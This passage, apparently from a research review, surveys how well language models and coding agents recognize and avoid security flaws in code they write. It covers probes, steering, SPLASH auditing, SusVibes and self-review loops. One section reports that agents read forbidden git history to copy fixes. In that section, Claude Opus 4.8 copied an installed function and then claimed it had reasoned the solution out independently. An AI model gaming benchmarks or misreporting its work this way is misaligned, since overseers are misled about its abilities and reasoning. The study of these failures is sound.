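| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51% | 69% | 83.8% | 83.3% | 70.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 49% | 79% | 76.8% | 84.3% | 79.9% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40% | 82% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

The probes did better than the models' answers, but the comparison favors them. Each probe learned from about 50 to 150 labeled functions, while the prompt contained four. The 14B model also gave no usable answer to 27% of the questions, which counted as wrong. About 55% of its usable answers were right. For SQL injection, it gave no usable answer on 78% of the flawed functions and 91% of the sound ones, whereas its probe classified all the test functions correctly. That difference may reflect the model's ability to follow the answer format more than hidden knowledge.

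The 32B version, which followed the format, flagged 99% of the functions with SQL injection and passed 68% of the secure ones, but it flagged almost none of the memory flaws in C. The 14B probe did much better on those, though it was also less accurate on C, at about 70% compared with 90% on the mostly Python types. The accuracies for each type are all multiples of 10%, which suggests ten test functions per type, so differences of a few points mean little.

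The steering results are less convincing. Yu and colleagues ran the probes at every new token and added a correction only when a probe detected a risk, weakening the correction as the program grew longer. This raised the 7B model's share of secure programs by 7.5 points but did not help the other two models. The paper's headline gains of 8.9 points in security and 2.1 in function both come from the 7B model, but from different ways of computing the correction. The 2.1-point gain amounts to three or four exercises.

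When Yu and colleagues subtracted the probes' directions in the 7B model, the share of secure code rose from 76.8% to 80.4%, though it should have fallen. They suggest that the corrections for the nine types partly cancel out when added together, which is possible. In the 3B model, the share fell as expected, from 83.8% to 81.0%.

The study measured security and function on different tasks, so it doesn't report how often code is both secure and working. Strong steering did make code less likely to work. When the correction was not gradually weakened, the 7B model's security score was 85.8%, but its HumanEval score dropped from 79.9% to 69.6%.

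### Which parts of the network drive the flaw

In the summer of 2026, Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, tested directly whether the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that encode a flaw also cause it. They sampled ten programs per task, labeled them with CodeQL, and matched safe and vulnerable programs that the model had written for the same ordinary prompt. This gave 4,260 pairs covering five types of flaw in Python. (They added 5,082 pairs in which the vulnerable program came from a prompt that requested the flaw, and used these only for the causal test.)

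Each type had a probe at every layer, trained on the average activation over all tokens of a program. The best layer reached between 71% and 87% accuracy. Since CodeQL supplied the labels, the probes learned to predict CodeQL's classifications, which often differ from a human's.

Yan and Yao also trained a probe on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads (32 per layer), which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Probes on 960 heads reached 65% accuracy for certificate validation, where a program fails to check that it is connected to the right server, but none did for path traversal, where a user-supplied file name leads outside the intended folder.

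Next they ranked the heads by probe accuracy, took the top 256 for each type of flaw, and knocked them out one at a time. A knockout sets the head's output to zero throughout the program. They then fed the model the safe and the vulnerable program in turn and computed the margin

m = log-probability of the safe program − log-probability of the vulnerable one

with each log-probability divided by the program's length. If the margin shrinks without the head, the head had been favoring safe code. If it grows, the head had been favoring the flaw.

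The attention heads whose activations best revealed the flaw were mostly not the ones that most affected the margin. For every type, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and causal effect was between −0.07 and +0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The most influential head ranked between 64th and 249th out of 256 in probe accuracy. But Yan and Yao never knocked out the other 768 heads, and a correlation among only the best-scoring heads can miss a relationship that holds across all of them. Removing one head at a time also misses effects that depend on several heads together.

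The researchers then steered the model twice with the same kind of direction, first at the attention heads with the highest probe accuracy and then at those with the largest causal effect. They used CodeQL to assess security and GPT-4.1 to assess whether each program worked.

| Flaw | Vulnerable, unsteered | Steered at probe heads | Steered at causal heads | Working, unsteered | Steered at probe heads | Steered at causal heads |
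|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% | 34.3% | 27.1% | 72.9% | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 52.9% | 17.6% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 78.4% |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 45.1% | 33.3% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 9.8% |
| Certificate validation | 5.9% | 9.8% | 7.8% | 41.2% | 55.2% | 60.8% |
| Unsafe loading of data | 64.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% | 58.8% | 70.6% | 54.9% |

Steering at the causal heads removed more vulnerabilities than steering at the probe heads, most clearly for cross-site scripting. The evidence is somewhat weaker than Yan and Yao's conclusion that causal tests find the heads that matter and probes do not. They chose the number of heads and the steering strength separately for each method and flaw, using the same tasks on which they report the results, and for cross-site scripting they steered the causal heads at twice the strength. Steering at the causal heads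 also broke more programs. The probe heads did better for three of the five flaw types on the study's combined score, which multiplies the share of programs that work by the share without a flaw. The causal heads therefore have more influence over the output, but that influence isn't confined to security.

Their remedy, DuoSteer, adds a second direction for correct code at a separate set of causal heads. On tasks that load stored data, this cut the share of vulnerable programs from 64.7% to zero and raised the share that passed unit tests from 62.7% to 88.2%. For cross-site scripting, the vulnerable share fell to 3.9%, but the share that passed the tests also fell, from 86.3% to 78.4%. DuoSteer did not significantly improve results on path traversal.

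Steering along a probe's direction, as Yu and colleagues did, generally worked worse than steering along the difference of averages. For unsafe data loading, at the best layer, the probe's direction lowered the share of vulnerable code from 64.7% to 58.8%, while the difference of averages lowered it to 39.2%. The direction that best separates two groups of activations need not affect the model's later computation.

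Yan and Yao also looked at prompts that list the likely pitfalls. When such a prompt prevented a flaw, it shifted the output of the most influential head in a direction almost perpendicular to the steering direction. If these prompts work by activating dormant knowledge, they don't seem to do so along the steering direction, at least at that head.

### Ranking two versions and judging one

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, reached a less favorable result on what activations reveal. They studied eight open-weight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, using pairs of C functions from before and after a security fix. The largest analysis for which they give details had 1,618 pairs. They subtracted the average activations of the fixed versions from those of the vulnerable versions to get a direction, then tested it on new pairs. The vulnerable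 version lay further along this direction in 87–88% of pairs.

A probe that classified one function at a time did much worse, with a peak AUROC of 0.648. Given one random vulnerable function and one random sound function, it would rank them correctly about 65% of the time. If the scores follow bell curves, the best cutoff would classify only about 60% of functions correctly on a set that is half vulnerable.

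Both results can hold for the same activations. Suppose the login query scores 4 when built by joining strings and 3 when parameterized, while a program that unpacks archives scores 7 without a path check and 6 with one. Each flawed version scores higher than its fix, but no cutoff separates flawed from sound code, because the safe archive program scores higher than the flawed login query. A program's score depends mostly on what kind of program it is, and the flaw adds only a little. If the scores of flawed and sound programs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.648 means that the two averages are about half a standard deviation apart.

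The models' activations do contain a lot of information about the kind of code. When Melo and colleagues trained probes to tell different types of flaw apart, such as a buffer overflow from a resource leak, the median AUROC was 0.877. A probe can therefore seem to detect security flaws when it is only recognizing the kind of code. The probes of Yu and colleagues may have scored so well partly because they judged one type of flaw at a time, with a description and examples in the prompt, which removes much of the variation between programs.

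The 87–88% may also overstate how well the models understand security. Every pair consists of code from before and after a fix, so the direction may partly reflect edits in general. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and say they lacked suitable pairs of harmless edits in C for comparison. They controlled for length because the vulnerable versions were 20% longer on average, but they published figures for this control only for the single-function probe, not for the ranking.

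In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained probes on four types of flaw in Python and tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each fixed by changing one function. Across five open-weight models, the probes ranked the vulnerable version as more likely to be insecure than its fix in 61–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the flaw types used in training, they classified 72–77% of functions correctly.

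Wiryadi also asked the same models for a yes-or-no verdict, and they gave the same answer for both versions in 72–97% of cases. The probabilities they assigned to yes and no usually differed between the two versions even when the written answer did not. When the models reasoned before answering, ranking the two versions by these probabilities was right in 45–58% of cases. The probe did better for all five models, but the difference was statistically significant for only one. His results support the claim that activations contain a little more information about security than the model's answers do, which is narrower than the claim Yu and colleagues make. In preliminary runs on the flaws that mostly affect C and C++, his probes did no better than chance.

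### What "the model knows" can mean

These results complicate the claim that a model knows its code is insecure. Many models represent a vulnerable function differently from its fix, and some of that difference carries over between types of flaw. Melo and colleagues found that a direction from one family of flaws correctly ranked vulnerable and fixed versions from other families 84% of the time on average, though less often for injection attacks. In *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026), a single steering direction per model made the use of cryptographic functions safer across five models, several languages and different kinds of mistake. But a direction that helps with cryptography may not help elsewhere, and ranking two versions correctly doesn't establish that the model can recognize a flaw when it sees only one version.

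A developer who asks whether a function is safe usually has only one version of it. This may partly explain why GPT-5.5 flagged most of the secure programs in the CyberNative test as well as the vulnerable ones. Code reviewers have both the old and new versions, and Melo and colleagues recommend ranking for code review.

The probes of Yu, Melo and Wiryadi read a finished function, and Yan and Yao averaged over every token of a program, including those after the flaw. These measurements don't show that the information was available when the model chose between a quote mark and a placeholder. To support the view that a model knows about the risk but ignores it while writing, a probe would have to detect the risk at that token or earlier.

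Wendlinger and colleagues say that models are often "aware" of flaws as they write them. They derived a security direction from pairs of secure and insecure snippets and measured how closely the activation at each token of a program aligned with it. In their example, tokens in a function that hashes passwords securely aligned with the direction, while tokens in a version that uses MD5, an outdated hash function, pointed the opposite way. This suggests that the signal appears at the insecure token. However, many texts describe MD5 as insecure, so a model could associate the word with insecurity without having judged whether its use here is dangerous, and "aware" is a strong word for that association.

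Most of these studies use models with 7 to 15 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the activations. The results may not hold for Claude or GPT models, which are much better at finding flaws and whose activations are not public.

### Why a missing check is harder to find than a bad line

The MD5 example also has a bad token to look at. An omission, such as a missing check on a file name, does not. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, give an example from DeepSeek-Coder-33B. The task was to extract an archive into a folder, and the model first wrote a function that checks each file's destination before extracting anything. When they changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the description, the model left out the check and went straight to this call:

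```python
tar.extractall(dest_path)
```

The same call appears in both versions. An archive containing a file named `../../etc/passwd` can now write outside the folder, but no token in the new program is wrong in itself. (The original check isn't watertight either. It compares paths character by character, so it would let a file into a neighboring folder whose name begins the same way.)

Flaws that consist of missing code are common, but it is unclear whether they are the typical flaw. Rahman and colleagues call them the dominant pattern. Yan and Yao had GPT-4.1 label how the safe program in each of their 4,260 pairs differed from the vulnerable one. Weighted by the number of pairs, the safe program added a check in about 28%, replaced a dangerous function with a safe one in about 30%, and showed no single clear pattern in 37%. The proportions depend heavily on the type of flaw. Added checks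 accounted for 44% of the differences in cross-site scripting but only 10% in unsafe loading of data, where the usual fix is to call a different function.

Missing input checks may be easier to predict before the model starts writing than flaws that depend on one local choice, such as a weak algorithm. Sternfeld and colleagues made small changes to prompts for three coding models and trained probes on the activation at the prompt's last token. The average AUROC was 0.753 for flaws that involve missing input checks and 0.674 for flaws that depend on a local choice. This may be because a check requires a plan for the whole function, while the model can leave the choice of algorithm until it reaches that line. However, these probes predicted whether a program would work, or would both work and be secure. Since Di Cicco found that a prompt's activations also predict ordinary correctness, part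 of the signal may be unrelated to security.

### Token probabilities under a security review

Rahman and colleagues' SPLASH looks for both kinds of flaw using the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, without reading activations. These probabilities depend on the instruction the model gets. The method removes the comments from a finished program and shows it to an auditing model with two different instructions. One is to review the code for security vulnerabilities from an attacker's point of view, and the other is to review its readability and style. In both cases, the model is also told to output the code unchanged if nothing needs fixing.

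The auditing model doesn't actually write a reply. SPLASH feeds it the original program token by token and records how probable each token was as the next one. The difference for token *t*, which Rahman and colleagues call audit pressure, is

d(t) = log p(token | style review) − log p(token | security review)

A high value means a security reviewer would probably have changed the code at that point, while a style reviewer would have left it alone. SPLASH sets negative values to zero, adds up the rest for each statement, and marks the statement with the highest total as the suspected flaw.

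In one example, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B wrote a program that evaluated a user's mathematical expression with the unsafe function `eval`. Right after `eval`, the security review gave a 74% probability to the start of a safer call and less than 1% to the token actually in the program. The style review gave that token 51%, so the audit pressure there is at least log(0.51/0.01), or about 3.9. While writing the program, the model had been most uncertain on a different line, a harmless list of forbidden words.

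When a check is missing, SPLASH marks the code that follows the place where the check belongs. In the archive example, a security reviewer would probably start a loop over the files before calling `tar.extractall`, so the first token of the extraction line becomes improbable. SPLASH then marks that line even though nothing on it needs to change. Detecting missing checks this way is an advantage over static analyzers, which mostly look for dangerous code that is present.

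SPLASH ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of 4,091 insecure programs, compared with 9% for a random order. Static analyzers located the flaws in these programs, so missing checks are underrepresented. Rahman and colleagues therefore also used 808 pairs of reference solutions, in which the differing lines show where the flaw is. SPLASH put a changed line first in 77% of the pairs, compared with 27% for a random order. These are short benchmark programs, however, and the success rate dropped from 98% in generated programs of 3–6 statements to 29% in those with 36 or more.

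Asking a model directly about vulnerabilities works about as well as SPLASH for choosing between programs. Rahman and colleagues collected up to six programs per model and task, and kept the 1,305 sets that contained both secure and insecure working code. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the auditor, SPLASH picked a secure program in 74.3% of the sets. Choosing by the same model's probability of answering yes to a plain question about vulnerabilities succeeded in 74.2%, and choosing at random succeeded in 54%. When the models audited their own programs, the rate was 67.5%, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worse than random. A small model's activations may therefore separate flawed from fixed code even when its own review is no help in choosing secure programs.

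As with the activations in Melo and colleagues' study, comparing programs worked better than judging them one at a time. Rahman and colleagues tested SPLASH on a sample of working programs, with the threshold set so that it flagged 12% of the secure ones. It caught 32% of the insecure ones, compared with 21% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Choosing the best of several programs helps only if at least one is secure, but for 86% of the insecure working programs, all the other programs written for the same task were insecure too. About 37% of all working programs were insecure, so if flaws occurred independently, two other programs for the same task would both be insecure only about 14% of the time. A developer who compares three versions of an insecure function will often find that they all lack the same check. The models' uncertainty distinguished insecure from secure programs only weakly, with an AUROC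 of 0.61.

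## Coding agents working in real software projects

Comparing several finished programs does little good when they all lack the same security check. A coding agent can also read the rest of the project, see how neighboring functions treat user input, run the tests and revise its work before delivering it. But in real projects, agents still write mostly insecure code on tasks where human developers once made security mistakes, and some of their better scores reflect fixes they looked up or remembered.

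### Features that developers once got wrong

SusVibes, the benchmark behind *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, contains 186 feature requests for 100 open-source Python projects. In each case, the project's developers once wrote a vulnerable version of the feature and later fixed it. The researchers turned each fix into a task in four steps:

1. They went back to the version of the project just before the fix and had a coding agent delete the vulnerable feature.
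2. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature in the style of a GitHub issue, under instructions not to mention security.
3. A third agent checked whether the request justified every line of the repaired feature. If it did not, the researchers deleted a larger piece of code and tried again.
4. They ran the tests. Those that the developers had added with the fix became the security tests, and the older ones became the functional tests. The vulnerable version had to pass only the functional tests, and the repaired version had to pass both kinds.

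This procedure reduced about 20,000 recorded fixes to 200 tasks. Five engineers then examined the security tests, because a test written for one fix may reject a different but equally secure solution. They found that 6.5% of the tests were tied to the original fix and that another 44% might reject unusual secure solutions. After they revised the tests, 186 tasks remained. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions change 175 lines on average.

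The best-known result is for Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, running in SWE-agent, an open-source framework that lets a model browse and edit a project. It produced working code on 106 of the 186 tasks (57.0%), but only 22 of those solutions (11.8% of all tasks) were also secure, so about 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable. Across all 12 combinations of model and framework, the share of tasks solved with code that was both working and secure ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%.

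The prompt told the agents to follow best security practices, so this isn't strictly default generation. As in the other benchmarks, the tasks also make flaws likely, and the original developers would have scored zero on them.

Some of the flaws are well known. In wagtail, a system for managing websites, the agent wrote code that turns stored links into HTML. The code copied any address into the page, including `javascript:` addresses that run an attacker's code when clicked. Others are subtle. In the web framework Django, the agent rewrote the function that checks a password, and its version returned immediately if the account had no usable password. Django takes longer to respond when a username doesn't exist, so an outsider can find out which accounts are real by timing the responses. A general reminder might prevent the first flaw but probably not the second.

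### Naming the weakness in advance

SusVibes tested two kinds of hint on the same agent. The first required the agent to choose the most relevant weaknesses from a list of CWE types before writing any code. The second named, in the prompt, the type of weakness the task was designed to test.

| What the agent received | Working solutions | Also secure | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
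| General reminder | 106 | 22 | 79% |
| Reminder, then its own choice of likely weaknesses | 93 | 27 | 71% |
| Reminder and the actual weakness | 103 | 28 | 73% |

A hint naming the right weakness produced only six more secure solutions out of 186, but with BRACE, a similar hint removed most of the flaws that the tests could detect in short programs. The name of the weakness is less useful in a large project, because the agent must also work out where untrusted data enters and what the surrounding code already guarantees. The hints might help current models more, because those models are much more capable than Claude 4 Sonnet.

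When the agent chose for itself which security weaknesses to consider, it produced 13 fewer working solutions. Some insecure solutions became secure, while others that had been both working and secure stopped working. The researchers suggest that the agent paid so much attention to security that it missed functional requirements.

### Four newer models and what helped them

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov tested two Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 coding tasks. Kabanov is an MIT research affiliate and a former Google manager, according to IT Ops Query's *Ex-Google indie researcher analyzes AI code security gaps*. Checkmarx, which sells application-security tools, paid for the study. Checkmarx states in *Capability Without Security* that Kabanov's organization, The Weather Report, kept control of the design and conclusions.

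In *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that models wrote working code on 83–95% of tasks from SusVibes and CyberSecEval, the second of which uses short snippets. An earlier generation of models did so on 44–61%. Only 24–36% of the newer models' answers were both working and secure. Checkmarx instead gives 24–36% as the share of working code that was secure, which would lower the share of all answers that were both working and secure by at most six points. In one of the tests, the model that wrote the most working code ranked last for security.

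Kabanov then tried several ways to raise the secure share.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 24–36% working and secure |
| Reminder to follow security best practice | 1 to 8 points more on the repository tasks |
| More reasoning | No gain in security, and half as many working solutions |
| A threat model before the code | 43–49% working and secure |
| A threat model before the code and a security review after it | 47–56% working and secure |

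A threat model is a written list of what could be attacked, how, and what would prevent it. The threat model accounted for most of the improvement, and the review added only a few points. Together, the two steps made computing costs four to five times as high as for writing the code alone, and about half of the tasks still ended in code that was insecure or did not work.

The drop in working solutions that Kabanov found with more reasoning is surprising, because Wu and colleagues ran six agents at their highest reasoning settings and the agents still wrote working code on 73.6–91.3% of the tasks. More reasoning therefore doesn't generally halve the number of working solutions, and something in Kabanov's setup, such as a limit on time or output, may explain the drop.

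Threat modeling produced a much larger gain than the five additional solutions Claude 4 Sonnet got from choosing likely weaknesses. Newer models may be better at using their own analysis. The tasks also differ, and a threat model is more specific than a list of CWE numbers because it has to describe what an attacker could do to a particular feature.

### Plans that name a defense the code omits

Lagonsin reports that in several cases Kabanov examined, the model described the exact defense the task needed in its planning notes, then wrote a vulnerable program. Eran Kinsbruner, a vice president at Checkmarx, concludes that models "often know better and do it anyway". The same thing happened with the subdomain program in the *SecReason* experiments, where the model listed `#` as an invalid character and then wrote a check that allowed it.

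One SusVibes task shows how small such an omission can be, although the case study reproduces only the agent's code and not its plan. The project, aiohttp-session, lets a website remember who is logged in. A stored session contains the user's data and the time of its creation, and the site can set a maximum age. In simplified form, the secure version does this:

```python
self._max_age = max_age
created = data.get("created")
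session_data = data.get("session")

age = now - created if created else 0
if max_age is not None and age > max_age:
    session_data = None

if session_data is not None:
    self._mapping.update(session_data)
```

SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro stored the maximum session age and read the session's creation time, but it never compared the two. In the simplified version, the three lines starting with `age = ...` are missing. The site works normally, but a session cookie copied from a shared computer still works months later, however short a limit the site has set. The agent presumably knew how to write such a simple comparison. It may have assumed that another part of the project discards old sessions.

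Cases like these are good evidence that a model can name a defense and still omit it, but they don't show how often this happens. A model that lists many defenses for every task will sometimes include the right one by luck. SusVibes measured this by having the agent choose weakness types in advance. The agent chose 7.2 types per task, although most tasks had only one. The list included the right type for about 56% of its working but insecure solutions.

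Seven random picks from the benchmark's 79 weakness types would include the right one only 9% of the time, so the agent clearly had some idea of the risk. But more than 90% of the types it listed were not the one the task tested. When a solution both worked and was secure, the list included the right type about 67% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that identifying the weakness helps, which is plausible, but there were only 27 secure solutions, and a difference of this size could easily be chance.

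*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined records of GPT-5.6 Sol's work on SusVibes and marked whether the model had planned for the relevant risk, written a protection against it, or tested for it. Among working solutions, planning for the right risk had a correlation of 0.285 with passing the security tests, and writing a protection had a correlation of 0.469, corresponding to about 8% and 22% of the variation in the outcome. Solutions with a relevant plan were therefore somewhat more likely to be secure, but much can go wrong after planning. Even writing a protection against the right risk often isn't enough, because the protection may be incomplete.

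Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen 3.5 35B, an open-weight model, on examples of secure code and of planning and testing for security. On 78 SusVibes tasks involving types of weakness absent from the training data, the best version raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure from 7.7% to 19.2%. Much of this gain came from writing more working code, as the share of solutions that worked rose from 20.5% to 38.5%. The share of working solutions that were secure rose from 38% to 50%.

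In small models, the code matches the plan even less closely. *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, which had to explain their reasoning before writing each C++ function from 166 sections of public requirements documents. With an instruction to write secure code, the share of reasoning steps about validation, memory safety, threats and prevention rose from 7.1% to 18.1%, and the share of functions with a recognizable check rose from 23% to 39%. But at least half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check contained none.

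That last figure is rough because the researchers searched for keywords, and a word such as "ensure" or "empty" counted as mentioning a check. They also found that security talk increased about as much for requirements unrelated to security as for those related to it. In models this small, a plan that mentions validation may do little more than repeat the instruction. Frontier models probably write more specific plans, but anyone who treats a named defense as evidence of knowledge should also count the unnecessary defenses that a plan names.

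### Rules that the specification leaves out

An agent can also omit a defense because nobody told it the rule. For example, a specification for a booking site may say that users can cancel bookings without saying whether they can cancel someone else's. In *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark*, Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues (2026) at the software company EPAM Systems tested how much it helps to write such rules down. They had GPT-5.3-Codex build the server for a tennis-court booking site under three conditions. In the first, the agent received only a detailed functional specification. The second added ASVS, a public standard of general security requirements for applications. The third instead added a security document for this particular site, covering its users, data, threats and rules.

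The researchers then ran 221 hidden tests against each server. The table gives the number of failures in the most common outcome of three runs per condition.

| Category | Tests | No security requirements | General standard | Security document for the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business logic | 43 | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Conformance to the interface specification | 34 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Input validation | 38 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
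| Authorization | 30 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Authentication | 28 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten other categories | 48 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| All | 221 | 50 | 42 | 36 |

Without any security requirements, the agent passed 55 of the 58 tests on authentication and authorization. It evidently needed no reminder to use what it knew about logins and permissions on this familiar kind of website. Most failures were elsewhere, especially in rules specific to the site. For example, nobody should be able to demote the last administrator or reopen a booking that has ended, and managers should control only their own courts. The security document includes these rules, unlike the general standard, and eight of the 14 failures it removed were in business logic.

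These results suggest that some of the apparent gap in realistic tasks comes from missing information. However, the nine remaining business-logic failures could be the kind of omission Kabanov describes, in which the agent has the rule but does not implement it. Grynets and colleagues didn't trace each rule from the document to the code, so it is impossible to tell which of the nine rules the agent had seen.

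The total also includes 13 or 14 conformance failures, such as a wrong response format, that are not vulnerabilities. Repeated runs differed by at most two failures, so the improvement is not random variation, but it comes from one application and one model. The same team designed the security document and the tests, so the document may cover the tested rules unusually well.

In a separate experiment, Grynets and colleagues tested whether a model could write such a security document itself. They gave it a description of a different system, a browser isolation service, and compared the threats and risks it listed with those in an existing expert analysis it had not seen. The model fully matched 5 of the 11 threats and 4 of the 6 risks, and partly matched the rest. The researchers judged the matches by hand, so the partial ones depend on how lenient they were. Still, the result supports Kabanov's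 finding that writing a threat model first is worthwhile.

### Fixes that agents copied or remembered

SusVibes tasks come from public projects, and the fix for each vulnerability is public too. An agent that finds or remembers the fix can pass the security test without recognizing any risk. Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools, maintains a public ranking of commercial agents on the 200-task version of SusVibes and found that agents often pass this way.

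In April 2026, Compagna reported in *Is AI Coding Safe?* that agents had read the fixes in the projects' git history, the record of all past changes, even though the prompt prohibited this. SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 163 of 200 tasks. Wang and colleagues, some of whom had built SusVibes, also saw agents search online for the original fixes and blocked such searches in their own tests.

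By June, after Endor Labs had strengthened its instructions and checks, the most common problem was that models reproduced fixes they apparently knew from training. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, counted 182 confirmed cases of what he calls cheating, and 137 were of this kind. The evidence is details that a model is unlikely to invent, such as long comments copied word for word or the catalog number of a vulnerability that the prompt never mentioned. For a feature in the Plone content-management system, the agent's code included a two-line comment from the real fix about which file types a browser may display.

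In six cases, the agent's working folder contained a copy of the fixed code. In a task on the Mako template library, Claude Opus 4.8 found an installed copy of the library and printed the finished function. It then wrote that this copy confirmed the solution it had "reasoned out independently", and reproduced the function character for character. Compagna found no earlier draft or idea of the solution in the record of its work. An agent's account of its reasoning can therefore be poor evidence of what it knew.

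Endor Labs corrected its scores for these cases and began checking whether the specific security tests passed, instead of comparing the number of failures with the number allowed.

| Agent and model | Working, before | Working, after | Secure and working, before | Secure and working, after | Flagged solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 73.7% | 23.5% | 14.5% | 28 |
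| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.9% | 75.4% | 24.7% | 20.7% | 23 |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 87.2% | 84.9% | 23.5% | 24.0% | 7 |

The correction moved GPT-5.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Cursor, the previous leader. The corrected scores may be too low for models with many flagged solutions. All of the scores are consistent with a fixed total of 179 tasks, which suggests that a flagged solution counts as a failure, even though the model might have written secure code without remembering the fix. On the other hand, Compagna can detect recall only when it leaves distinctive traces, so a model that remembers the idea of a fix and writes it in its own words would not be flagged.

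In Compagna's tests, 7.8% of solutions from Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent were both working and secure, compared with 24.0% from GPT-5.5 in Cursor. The secure share of working solutions doubled from 14% to 28%, which is progress, though most working solutions are still vulnerable. His later figures don't support his April conclusion that agents were not getting better at writing safe code.

Copied and remembered fixes raise the security scores, so they can't explain why those scores are low, but they do make the gap harder to measure. A model that saw a vulnerability report in training may also recognize the flaw more easily on review, so memory can inflate both the security and review scores, and nobody has measured by how much. Kabanov's figures may include some recalled fixes, since part of his test came from SusVibes. But remembering a flaw doesn't guarantee avoiding it. Lagonsin reports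 that the models reproduced known vulnerabilities even when these had been public before training.

Wu and colleagues tried to prevent copying in their benchmark by removing the git history, compiled files and installed copies from every project and giving the agents no network access. Models could still remember some of the 150 vulnerabilities from training, since 115 are public. They are much less likely to have seen the other 35, which are in Java applications that security experts built from flaws in their own companies' code. The best agent's secure-and-working rate was 25.1%, close to the best corrected score on SusVibes, although the tasks differ.

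Wu and colleagues' benchmark also tests each vulnerability in three sizes of task: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. No agent wrote working and secure code at all three sizes for more than 12% of the vulnerabilities. This figure would be close to the best agent's overall rate of 25% if success depended only on whether a model knew about the vulnerability, and below 2% if the three attempts were unrelated. Some of the drop from 25% is due to code for larger tasks that didn't work at all, but they report that the agents rarely carried a protection over from one size to the others.

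## Loops in which a model reviews and repairs its own code

Because an agent may not carry a protection from one task to the next, a developer can ask it to check every program before delivering it. In a self-review loop, the model writes a program, looks for flaws and rewrites the program if it finds any, sometimes for several rounds. Kabanov found that a security review after the code was written raised the share of programs that were both secure and working by only a few percentage points. That is a smaller gain than one would expect if models recognize many of the flaws they fail to avoid.

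### How many flaws a loop can remove

A loop removes a flaw only if the review finds it and the rewrite then fixes it. It can also add flaws, when the reviewer raises a false alarm and the model damages a secure program while rewriting it. If F of N programs are vulnerable at the start, the number of vulnerable programs after one round is

left = F × (1 − r × p) + (N − F) × (1 − s) × d

Here *r* is the reviewer's recall and *s* its specificity. Repair success, *p*, is the share of correctly flagged programs that the model then fixes, and *d* is the share of needless rewrites that introduce a flaw.

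Suppose 56 of 100 programs are vulnerable, about the rate that Blain and Noiseux measured, and a reviewing model detects 79% of them, the recall in their review test. *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents* (Gong, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports a 55% success rate when GPT-4 repaired its own programs. At that rate, ignoring any damage from repairs, 56 × (1 − 0.79 × 0.55) gives about 32 programs that would still be vulnerable, more than half of the original 56. The three numbers come from different models and tasks, so this result is only an illustration.

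In this example, repair limits the loop more than review does. Perfect recall with the same repair success would leave 25 vulnerable programs, while perfect repair with the same recall would leave 12.

The damage term is probably small if it counts only new vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 flagged 76% of the secure programs in the CyberNative test, and at that rate the loop would needlessly rewrite 33 of the 44 secure programs. If 2% of those rewrites introduced a flaw, the loop would add less than one vulnerable program. The needless rewrites would have to introduce flaws 73% of the time to cancel out the repairs. The loop is more likely to do harm by breaking working programs, which the formula doesn't count. It would rewrite about 78 programs to remove the flaws from 24, and each rewrite carries that risk.

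More rounds help, but how much depends on whether the reviewer misses the same flaws each time. If the misses were random, three rounds would leave about 10 of the original 56 programs vulnerable. If the reviewer missed the same 21% every time, three rounds would leave about 16, and no number of rounds would bring the total below 12.

### GPT-4 as a reviewer and repairer

Gong and colleagues tested models from 2023 and early 2024, so their figures are out of date, but their experiment is still useful because it measured finding and fixing vulnerabilities separately. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Code Llama and CodeGeeX2 each completed 121 short Python tasks from a benchmark called SecurityEval, in which each task is prone to a particular weakness. A program counted as vulnerable if a human reviewer or either of two analyzers, CodeQL and Bandit, flagged it, and 369 of the 484 programs were vulnerable by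 this standard. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then judged all 484 programs, using a prompt that named and defined the weakness to look for.

GPT-4 judged 90 of its own 121 programs correctly. Since 91 of them were vulnerable, always answering "vulnerable" would have been correct for 91. Gong and colleagues conclude that neither model can reliably identify flaws in generated code, mainly because of false alarms.

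That conclusion is too harsh on GPT-4, because accuracy is a poor measure when three quarters of the programs are vulnerable. Gong and colleagues divide GPT-4's 15 false alarms by all 484 programs, which gives 3.1%. The false-alarm rate is usually calculated from secure programs alone, and only about 115 programs were secure, so the rate is 10–13%. GPT-4 gave 123 wrong answers, so about 110 must have been missed flaws. The same calculation works for GPT-3.5.

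| Reviewer of all 484 programs | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Recall + specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | about 31% | about 83% | about 115% |
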